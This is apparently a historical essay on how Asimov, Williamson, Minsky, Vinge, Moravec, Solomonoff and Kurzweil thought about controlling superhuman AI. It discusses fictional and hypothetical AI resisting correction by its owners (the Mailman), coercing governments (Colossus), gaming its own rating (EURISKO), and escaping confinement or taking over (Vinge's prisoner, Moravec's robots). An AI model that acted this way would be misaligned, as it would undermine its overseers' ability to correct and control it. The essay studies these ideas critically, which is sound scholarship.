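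Isaac Asimov's robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov got his plots from the ways these reasonable rules fail. In "Runaround" (1942), an engineer on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. The casual order carries little weight, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's drive to protect itself, so the two balance at a certain distance from the selenium, and the robot circles it. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy extend the first law from individuals to humanity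 as a whole, and quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them.

The stories expose two weaknesses in the laws. Ranking the rules does not settle what a robot will do when a weak order conflicts with a strong drive, and the word "harm" is open to interpretation. But Asimov's tone is often reassuring, because an expert usually works out what has gone wrong and the robots remain well-meaning.

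In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They carry it out by taking over every activity in which a person might get hurt, which leaves people with nothing to do. They also lobotomise those who resist, as lukeprog notes. lukeprog reads the story as an early account of how fragile human values are when somebody tries to write them into a machine. The directive covers safety and service but omits everything else people care about, such as choosing for themselves. Good proposed "the aim of serving human beings" for machines twelve years after Williamson had described what might happen if they were given it.

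D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) gives a darker version of Good's idea that American and Russian machines might join together. In the novel, the American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus prevents war between the superpowers, as its makers intended, but by ruling them. C. M. Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, made a related argument the same year. He argued that a government would get poor advice if it restricted the information its machine received, but would virtually hand over control of the country if it did not. He expected competition between nations to push them towards the second choice.

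A story can show that a goal which sounds complete has a gap in it, and one plausible case is enough to do so. Williamson's robots are a better test of the goal "serve human beings" than anything in Good's monograph. These stories are not evidence that such outcomes are likely, however, because a novelist decides what happens. The use of fiction also meant that a busy engineer could dismiss the whole subject as talk of genies.

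### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

In November 1984, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, published a warning about machine goals in a book by Vernor Vinge.

In the novella *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), computer outlaws fight a mysterious figure called the Mailman, who is taking over the US government's computer systems. At the end, an old programmer called Erythrina explains that the Mailman was a program. The National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of its systems by writing a kernel, a small core program that would live inside large networks and slowly grow in power, regardless of its operators' mistakes or policies. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy running. Erythrina says the Mailman "was only doing what he had been designed to do" in protecting the system from everyone, including its owners.

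This is a clear case of a badly specified goal. The designers wanted to prevent careless operators from spoiling the guardian, but their design also prevented operators from correcting it. Erythrina solves the problem by adapting the kernel to hold her own personality, and the hero decides not to stop her because he trusts her. By putting a good person into the machine, Vinge avoided the question of how to write good goals into it.

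Minsky's afterword survives in three versions. The account below follows the text in the 1984 book. *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984) and a web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), put the first two risks in the opposite order. The web version is dated 1 October 1984 but has a note that Minsky had "considerably revised" it. Its sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous" is not in the printed book, so it cannot safely be dated to 1984.

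Minsky predicted that programmers would soon stop writing out detailed procedures. Instead, they would express what they wanted through gestures, examples and ordinary language, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He welcomed this but thought it carried three serious risks.

The first was self-deception. Minsky rejected as pre-Freudian the idea that people know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. That idea assumes a pure self with unmixed wishes inside the mind, and "We simply aren't made that way", he wrote. Suppose that someone asks a machine to arrange his week as he would really like it. He wants to finish his book, but he also wants to see his children and to do nothing at all. Even a perfect description of his mind would not settle the matter, because his wishes conflict. Minsky's objection goes deeper than Wiener's worry that people would fail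 to convey their purpose to a machine, since it implies that they may have no single purpose to convey.

The second risk was letting a servant, whether a program or a person, choose the means. The more methods the servant may use, the more ways things can go wrong, and people may realise too late that the servant has misinterpreted their goals. Minsky's examples included the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had used both in 1960, although Minsky did not mention him here.

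Minsky called the third risk the ultimate one. He thought people would be tempted to build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly to gain that power and partly out of laziness, because a sufficiently clever program might spare them the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes might well begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" Wiener had said in 1964 that a machine could give people what they asked for but could not tell them what to ask for. Minsky thought people would ask machines to tell them anyway. He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's.

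Minsky's examples of this last danger were Williamson's robots, Colossus, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the Mailman, who he said "has motives of its very own". That is an odd description, because according to Erythrina the Mailman's motive came from its designers. The Mailman is a better example of Minsky's second risk, a servant with too much freedom to choose its means.

The afterword reaches level 3. Minsky gave two reasons why goals are hard to set and, unlike Wiener, connected them with self-improvement. He said that people would have to invent new technologies for "expressing intentions", but these were meant to make programming easier and were themselves the source of the risks. He proposed no research on avoiding those risks. He ended by recommending that AI researchers concentrate on finding good ways to connect structures with functions through symbols.

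### Why the afterword had so little visible effect

The warning takes up three paragraphs of a long essay. Most of the rest previews Minsky's theory that the mind is a society of simpler processes, which control one another through symbols without understanding how the others work. A reader could easily remember it as an essay about consciousness. One reader, writing about the 2001 reissue in *StillTrueNames*, took both the story and the afterword to be a description of the mind in terms of computation.

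Other readers were interested in the book's depiction of cyberspace. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reported that many veterans of the early internet credited the novella with shaping their ideas about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Abbate, in *True Risks?*, writes that it inspired a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. She quotes the virtual reality pioneer Mark Pesce, who called the story a road map and a project plan. People who read it as a plan for building cyberspace had urgent practical questions about names and passwords, and the Mailman was a villain the heroes had already beaten.

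Minsky's examples may not have helped, because they all came from legends, stories, novels or films, and none came from a working program. Wiener had at least given engineers familiar examples to argue with, such as a checkers player and a bottle factory.

These few reactions can't show that nobody took the warning seriously, since someone may have done so without leaving a record. Later writing gives it a minor place, as when lukeprog lists the afterword only as a "see also" under his entry for Williamson. Vinge almost certainly knew of the warning, because his own book included it nine years before *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) dismissed the idea of controlling superhuman machines with built-in rules.

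## Why did Vernor Vinge think superhuman machines could not be controlled?

Vinge came to the singularity through a problem in his own fiction. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his first sale to an American magazine, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to get the same treatment. When Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law*, a wiki page about writing clever characters, quotes Vinge's account of this from a note in a later collection of his stories. Vinge wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. He advised writers to keep their supermen offstage.

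Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and first published it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His complaint in this passage was that the future would be hard to predict, and he did not discuss whether the machines could be controlled.

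Vinge first discussed control in *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. All but one, the biological improvement of the brain, depend on computer hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was his main reason for expecting success within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting success within thirty years for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

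He also described how he might be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, but a minority suspected that computers were still ten billion times too weak. In notes he added in 2003, Vinge kept his predicted dates but now thought a better reason for doubt was that people might have the hardware and never manage to write the software. In all his arguments about control, he assumes that they do manage it.

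### Why a ban would fail

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only lets someone else get it first. Eric Drexler had already argued much the same in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularised nanotechnology and has a chapter on AI. He thought that even a worldwide halt to visible research would at most delay AI and let it mature in secret as computers grew cheaper. Only an immensely powerful world state could stop it for good, and he considered such a state a "bloodcurdling danger" in itself.

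This argument seems to conflict with the rest of Vinge's case. A government gains nothing by being the first to build a machine that nobody can control, so two rivals who both believed Vinge would have a reason to stop. The argument still holds because each small advance brings an advantage long before any machine is superhuman, and nobody can tell which advance will be the last safe one. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He had also used the idea in his Zones of Thought novels, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, scientists unknowingly trigger the Blight, an entity that destroys one civilisation after another.

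A ban would therefore have to cover work that still looked harmless and profitable. That would be very difficult, but Vinge did not show that it was impossible. He did not discuss treaties or inspections, although more than a hundred governments had signed a convention against chemical weapons two months before he spoke. He could have replied that automation, unlike nerve gas, makes a country richer.

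### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous, but he thought people could use them. As Vinge summarised the proposal, people would surround the machines with rules or physical barriers and examine any results before using them. The proposal has some merit, because people can often check an answer they could never have found, and a sealed machine that designs a better engine is useful even if it never touches one.

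Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that difference in speed, the prisoner would have about 1.9 years to think for every minute that passed for the masters.

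| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

If the masters spend an hour discussing whether to follow a piece of advice, the prisoner has more than a lifetime to prepare for their reply.

Vinge offered the millionfold figure only as an example, but Drexler had calculated the same figure. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler described a circuit-filled block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, which would use 15 megawatts of power and need three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would finish as much design work as an engineer does in a year.

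Relying on people to examine the results would also be impractical at this rate. In an hour, Drexler's machine would do 360 engineer-years of work. If checking a design takes a tenth as long as making it, each hour of output would need 36 engineer-years of checking. The owners would either leave the machine idle most of the time or start trusting designs that nobody had read properly.

However, speed helps the prisoner less than the table suggests. More time to think doesn't give him more information. If his masters send in one page an hour, he waits 114 years for each page and may know very little about them. He also can't escape by thinking alone, so somebody outside has to act on what he sends. Vinge's original wording makes this clear, because the prisoner gets free by giving "helpful advice". In the version for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge wrote only that the prisoner would find "a way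 to escape", which leaves out how he would do it.

Drexler's chapter suggests a further reply. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and thought that an engineering system might be easier to build than one that could pass for a person. A machine that understood engineering but not people would be poor at persuading anyone to release it. The people confining it would still not be entirely safe, because it could produce a design containing a part whose purpose nobody understood.

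Operators could also interrupt the prisoner's planning. Vinge expected a merely fast mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. If the operators restarted it from a saved copy every second, it would have 11.6 days of its own time to work on each question and would remember nothing of the previous one, so it could not develop a plan over centuries. Vinge did not consider this, or the simpler precaution of running the machine slowly.

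Such precautions make the machine less useful, though. A machine that forgets everything each second cannot carry out a long project, and an owner who accepts that limit will fall behind one who doesn't. A patient owner with no rivals could do a good deal to keep the machine confined, so the argument against confinement depends on competition more than Vinge's word "intrinsically" implies.

Vinge considered a fast human-level mind, which he called "weakly superhuman", the easier case. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from people as people differ from dogs, and he doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even after a thousand years of thought. If people could not confine a weakly superhuman mind, they would have no hope of confining one that was strongly superhuman.

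### Rules that cost too much

The other form of confinement was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals. Even if the rules worked, he argued, people would not buy machines that had them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

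Suppose a rule requires one company's machine to wait for a person's approval before each important step, and that approval takes a minute. At a million times human speed, the machine loses almost two years of its own time at each step, while a competitor's machine without the rule keeps working.

But some restrictions make a product more valuable. A bank would pay extra for a machine that could not move money without permission, because the bank would bear the loss from an unauthorized transfer. Competition removes the restrictions that protect somebody other than the buyer. Vinge did not make this distinction, though his argument needed it. His prediction is a good one if an unrestricted machine gives its owner most of the benefits and leaves the whole world with the risk.

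After dismissing the rules, Vinge added that "the Asimov dream is a wonderful one". He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He followed "safe wish" with "(whatever that means)", the closest he came to the problem that Wiener and Minsky had described, of saying what one really wants. A willing slave doesn't need strict rules, because it has no wish to break them, so it might lose little of its ability. Vinge did not follow this up, and he cut the passage from the magazine version.

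### Extinction and worse

Vinge wrote that if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, the world could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the scariest. He suggested thinking of the different ways people treat animals.

Vinge thought minds of roughly human ability would still be useful as components, in machinery or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might closely resemble people, except for a single-minded "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. Vinge feared that these minds might be the closest thing to human beings left.

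Somebody would presumably have given those minds their dedication, so Vinge seems to have assumed in this passage that a superhuman designer could choose what a lesser mind cares about. He did not ask whether human designers could do the same for the first superhuman mind.

### What Vinge recommended instead

Vinge had more hope for human influence before the singularity. He wrote that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things" and that people were free to set the initial conditions so that events went less badly. But he conceded that the right nudge might not be obvious.

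Vinge's 2003 notes are more specific about when planning might help. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and Vinge thought it would be very hard to plan for. In the worst case, an arms race, two countries would compress decades of espionage into the last few hours and surrender all human judgement to "some very destructive goals". In a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century, people would have time for careful experiments. The notes therefore give the speed of the transition more importance than the original essay did. They also make his pessimism conditional, since his example of a prisoner a million times faster than its masters applies to a hard takeoff.

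In the 1993 essay, Vinge proposed putting more effort into intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people cleverer. He thought this was probably easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He suggested that teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, that decision-support programs take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and that researchers connect computers to nerves. He noted that a connection carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus.

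The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. The superhuman beings would then remember where they came from, and unaltered humans could hope for kind treatment. Vinge had hoped to find something clearly safer than AI and admitted that he had not, although an amplified person starts out with human goals and so might seem to avoid the problem of choosing a machine's. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, so he thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

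Vinge's last suggestion was the "Meta-Golden Rule", which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He believed it came from Good and remembered hearing it in the 1960s, but could not find the source. The rule could apply up a chain of ever more intelligent machines, because each of them except the last will have a superior. But being kind to an inferior, such as a dog, gives a superhuman machine no reason to be kind to you. Vinge acknowledged that the benefit of following the rule was hard to state and that most of his friends did not believe in it. He thought that if people managed to follow it anyway, that might be some evidence that such kindness is possible. It would be weak evidence about minds that have nothing like a human upbringing.

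### Where the machine's wants come from

Vinge's remark about fang and talon weakens his argument about the locked house. That argument asked readers to put themselves in the machine's place, and a person locked in a house wants to get out. But if a machine built from scratch need not have human drives, it need not want to get out. Running a chess program a million times faster will help it find better moves, but won't make it try to escape.

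The argument needs a reason why an artificial mind would want to be free, just as Good's 1970 story needed a reason why a machine would want to stay switched on. Vinge wrote only that an intelligent machine of Good's kind would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison is unhelpful because rabbits did not design people, whereas whoever builds the first superhuman machine has at least some influence over what it does. The essay contains almost nothing about how to use that influence.

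Vinge could have drawn on an example in Drexler's book, published seven years before his essay. Drexler described EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and rated their value. One rule reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable new idea. The rating was meant to reward useful rules, but this one earned it without being useful. It was a real case of what Wiener had called a "nominal victory on points".

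Drexler called the rule a parasite and reported that Lenat had improved the program's "immune system" against such parasites. He did not present this as a warning about more powerful machines, but later in the chapter he warned about a "genie machine", an AI in charge of energy, materials and tiny robots that could build whatever its owner asked for. "What you ask for, it will produce", he wrote, and he thought Arabian legend gave people good reason to take the danger seriously. Vinge responded to Drexler on confinement but did not discuss the genie machine.

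### Does unknowability rule out reasoning about goals?

Vinge said little about what superhuman minds would want because he thought nobody could know. He told Kelly, in a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to 1995, that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and said that his basic idea had not changed since the early 1980s.

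But people can know a clever agent's aims without being able to predict its actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not have predicted its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. As the program got better, they could be less sure of its next move but more sure that it would win. *Vingean uncertainty* discusses the same example and explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

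This answers the strongest form of Vinge's claim well. Campbell was right that nobody could write the superman's story, because the writer would have to know the superman's individual moves. Choosing a machine's goals requires knowing much less. If the machine's moves are unpredictable, its goals matter more, because they are the main basis for predicting the outcome.

The example has limits. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because the rules of chess define winning exactly, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a good future. The programmers also could not have said in advance which pieces it would sacrifice to win. People would want to know what a superhuman machine would sacrifice for its goal, since it might harm them to achieve it.

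Vinge's best reply would come from the last part of his essay. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves, and to communicate much faster than speech allows. He thought such a world was too different to fit into the "classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate and unchanging minds. Deep Blue was a single program whose aim stayed fixed throughout a game. If a mind can merge with others and change its aims as it does so, people can infer little about its later aims from its first one. In a 1998 symposium on Vinge's ideas, transhumanists argued over what anyone could know about such minds.

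But this reply covers only what happens after the singularity. People would build the first machine before it, when Vinge agreed that they could still set initial conditions, and the machine's goals are an obvious candidate. He was also inconsistent about what would happen afterwards. He had little doubt that a confined mind would find a way out, predicted how superhuman minds would communicate, and described the jobs that they would give to lesser ones. If he could predict all that, he could also have asked what the machines would be trying to achieve.

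### How much did Vinge anticipate?

There is a strong case that the essay anticipated the later debate. Vinge described an AI that escapes by giving useful advice, a race in which caution is a disadvantage, and safety measures that fail in the market because they reduce performance. He also considered whether starting from human minds would be safer, but said he could not show that it would be. By 2003 he had added the speed of the transition to these concerns. Alignment researchers named a topic after him, and Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes "Vingean Reflection" among its problems.

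Most of what Vinge anticipated concerns control. His reasons why people would fail to restrain a superhuman mind are better developed than anything in Good's 1965 paper. He wrote only a few asides about where a machine's goals come from, and Minsky's afterword to Vinge's novella had already gone further on that question in three paragraphs.

The essay reaches level 2 on the scale. Vinge stated that a benign creature and one built on fang and talon might behave very differently, so the outcome depends on what the creature wants. He came near level 3 when he discussed immortality. He argued that a mind must keep growing to live indefinitely, and asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it had once been. In the *Wired* interview he compared that person to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which turns a bathtub blue and leaves some blue in a swimming pool, but is eventually poured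 into the Atlantic. Vinge was talking about himself, but the same might happen to any values people gave a machine that kept improving itself.

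## Why did Moravec, Kurzweil and other forecasters see little need for control?

Vinge thought that nobody could control superhuman machines, and the prospect frightened him. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that people would eventually lose control, but he thought of the machines as humanity's children and was mostly cheerful about it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, leaving no separate humanity to replace. Both men therefore had less reason than Vinge to worry. Moravec still worked out a system of control in more detail than Vinge ever did, because he wanted people to have a comfortable retirement before they lost control.

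### Machines as heirs

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) starts from the idea that people inherit both genes and culture. Genes once carried almost everything one generation passed to the next, but speech, books and computers have carried a growing share. In passages collected on the organism.earth page *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he predicts that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture will then no longer need human bodies, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He calls this a genetic takeover.

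In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec says that intelligent machines threaten our existence, because machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He argues for rushing to build them anyway, because a culture that stands still will die of something else, such as a virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun. Larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows quickly enough can keep ahead of them and has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

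The mathematics behind that phrase is sound. If a culture faces a 1% risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If growth instead halves the risk each century, to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, the risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

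But the same figures don't justify rushing. Waiting one more century before building the machines lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes a bad outcome from the machines even two points less likely. Moravec compared building the machines soon with never building them, and did not consider building them later and more carefully. His better argument against waiting was close to Vinge's. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot* (1998), he argues that every step towards intelligent robots brings wealth and competitive advantage to those who take it.

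Moravec also counts a culture as surviving when no people are left to take part in it. In the synopsis, he acknowledges that robots could displace people "from existence" rather quickly. He was less alarmed than many others because he considered the robots "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out.

### Laws built into what the machines want

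Moravec expected general-purpose robots to develop over four decades. The table follows the account that Moravec (1994) gave in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

| Generation | Decade | Comparable mind | What sets the robot's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Reptile | The program it is running |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Mammal | Modules that reward or punish its recent actions |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Primate | The same kind of modules, with practice in simulation |
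| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | Purposes that people state in words |

In a second-generation robot, one module might punish collisions and another might reward finishing a job quickly. Together they would define what the robot liked and disliked. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) conceded that the modules would interact with one another and with the robot's surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". He wanted factories to test new sets of modules in simulation first, because some would produce robots that endangered the people testing them.

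Moravec expected that people could give a fourth-generation robot a purpose such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and it would work out a detailed plan. He expected the reasoning programs behind such plans to find a correct solution, however much "subtlety and deviousness" it took. He meant this as praise, but Wiener had worried about the same combination of a briefly stated goal and a machine that will do anything to achieve it.

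Moravec expected that by about 2050 robots would run whole companies without human staff, and people would live on the taxes these companies paid. People would also keep the vote, which he saw no reason to extend to robots. He had few qualms about holding very superior minds in bondage, because "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". He thought evolution had already done something similar with worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers.

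His design for these companies separated their intelligence from their goals. Powerful modules would simulate the world and make plans, while much simpler ones would decide which outcomes were desirable. People would program the simpler modules with an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with weights to settle conflicts between laws. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations" of its laws, so people would need to tune it for a time until it followed the laws' intended spirit. If an accident or human malice produced a rogue company with "unpleasant goals", police clauses would lead the others to refuse it services or attack it. Antitrust clauses would make any company that grew too large split itself up.

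This takes Moravec to level 4 on the scale. He explained why aims are hard to set and proposed a method for setting them, three months after Vinge had dismissed built-in rules as too great a handicap. Moravec's scheme partly answers Vinge's objection, because the laws shape a company's aims instead of restricting its abilities and so need not slow it down. Every company on Earth would also have to adopt the laws, and the others would shun any that did not. Vinge could still have asked which government would impose the laws on its rivals' companies as well as its own.

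Moravec's own forecast creates a worse problem for the scheme. In the 1993 paper, he predicted that companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use them to manipulate people, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But those customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies. The companies could use ordinary advertising to influence who wrote their laws, without breaking any law, much as the machine in Good's 1970 story recommended its own operators. Moravec left the passage about manipulation out of the 1994 version and kept the voters in charge.

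Tuning also works best on mistakes that appear early and do little damage. A company could follow the spirit of its laws for years and then face an untested situation when it has far more power than it had during the tests.

### Superintelligent wildlife

The science fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Superhumanism*, a 1995 article in *Wired*. Platt reports telling him that the system seemed fundamentally unstable, since it used a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people built it, and that making the machines and the laws that controlled them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". He expected the best minds of the 21st century to work on it. Few people in the 1990s called the problem so important, but Moravec said this only in passing. His own work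 was on a robot that could find its way around a house.

Moravec expected the arrangement to break down in space. High taxes and strict laws on Earth would push companies to move their research to the asteroids. If one of them went bankrupt, its research station would carry on with nobody in charge, and the result, he told Platt, would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

In the 1994 paper, Moravec argued that the built-in laws would fade in space because machines far from people and taxes would rarely face situations where the laws applied, and because they would keep redesigning themselves with no voters to direct the changes. Former humans would join them, since he wanted to require anyone who chose a robot body to give up citizenship and leave Earth.

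Moravec still expected most of these beings to behave decently. They would live for a very long time and remember billions of past dealings, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. Each would also have a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed, because it could not foresee the effects of changing them. Constitutions that worked well would spread while the others died out.

Reputation gives a machine a good reason to deal fairly with partners it needs, but it protects people only if they have something to sell or if other machines care how people are treated. Moravec seemed to expect little of either. He wrote that a being that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its materials and useful thoughts used for somebody else's goals. This might be routine, he thought, for humans who stayed on Earth too long. He told Platt that humanity would not last long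 once the machines in space turned towards Earth, but that the takeover would be quick and painless. He said the machines would then recreate human civilisation in simulation, because they would be as interested in their origins as people are in the origins of life. That interest would not necessarily lead them to spare living humans.

The synopsis of *Robot* divides superintelligences into "tame" ones, which would support people "for a while", and "wild" ones, to which the future belongs. Moravec took the control of tame machines seriously, but he saw no need for it to last because he didn't regard its end as a defeat.

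Few of Moravec's early readers seem to have pressed him on the machines' goals. In December 1986, a referee advised Harvard University Press to publish *Mind Children*. The letter, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), is in a computer file labelled with the initials JMC, so it is probably by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". It lists nine things to fix, including the spelling of von Neumann, a mistake about matrix multiplication and too much wishful thinking about tiny computers. None concerns what goals the machines would have or whether people could keep them friendly. But a publisher's referee has a narrow job, so the letter is weak evidence of what the referee thought of the danger.

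Published critics were much angrier. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific". As Platt presents them, they were appalled by the idea of replacing people at all, so they would have had little reason to ask whether some kinds of replacement would be worse than others.

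### Machines as extra scientists

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and founded the mathematical theory of inductive inference, had a different reason for paying little attention to goals. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) treated intelligent machines as additions to the scientific community. His model has three quantities: the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines (*c*), the computing power that a dollar buys (*x*), and spending on the machines (*R*). Both *c* and *x* start at 1, while *R* stays constant.

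d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation says that money buys artificial scientists, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years if the community never grows. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives *x* in terms of *c*. Putting that back into the first equation gives

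d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

Growth now depends on the square of *c*, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. That takes about four and a half years if *R* is 1, 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21 and a half years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays the infinity by only 17 years. Solomonoff knew that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation no longer holds, and he settled for a hundredfold growth in scientific capacity. He estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later.

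He thought the result would be a severe "future shock", as if relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of a century's discoveries had all arrived in one year. He suggested that people cope by asking the machines to explain new technologies and predict the effects of policies.

Solomonoff made his one remark about a machine's goals when discussing predictions that make themselves true. If a trusted machine announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there. Either prediction would be correct. Solomonoff noted that one such prediction might hurt many people and another nobody, so people would want to give the predictor "ethical guidelines" or let a person decide which prediction to publish.

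This is a sharp observation, because even a machine that only answers questions can change what happens, and aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which accurate answer it gives. It puts Solomonoff at level 2, although he never suggested that machines might take over. He did not develop the observation, and his model had no place for it. The equations treat an artificial scientist exactly like a human one, with the same goals as its colleagues.

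### Kurzweil from 1990 to 2024

Kurzweil wrote about AI for more than thirty years, and his treatment of its dangers grew from almost nothing to a chapter. Luke Muehlhauser found no mention of AI risk in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), an imaginary reader asks Kurzweil whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the chance to expand our minds, and he answers, "Yeah, basically." The answer is candid but goes no further than level 1.

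*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made Kurzweil the best-known forecaster of the singularity. Burden and colleagues contrast its optimism about human-level AI with Vinge's concern, and note that Kurzweil confidently dated the singularity to 2045. But the book has a long chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. There Kurzweil discusses Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, including the warning that people must get a self-improving machine right the first time because nobody can recall it. Kurzweil accepted that no protection against such a machine could be absolute, because a greater intelligence would get around any safeguard designed by a lesser one. Vinge had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from the same premise.

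Kurzweil wanted to make the machines more likely to share human values. He thought the best way was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, and to keep a free market in which each new step in technology had to win buyers' acceptance. He admitted that this was vague.

The market part of the answer is somewhat persuasive. If a robot vacuum cleaner damages the curtains, people return it, and the manufacturer learns something about what they want. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, traces this kind of confidence to postwar liberalism, and counts the market's power to organize knowledge among the forces that transhumanists expected to shape the future. But buyers can reject a product only for harms that they notice and that affect them. They also need to be able to return it, which Kurzweil had just conceded might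 be impossible with a self-improving AI.

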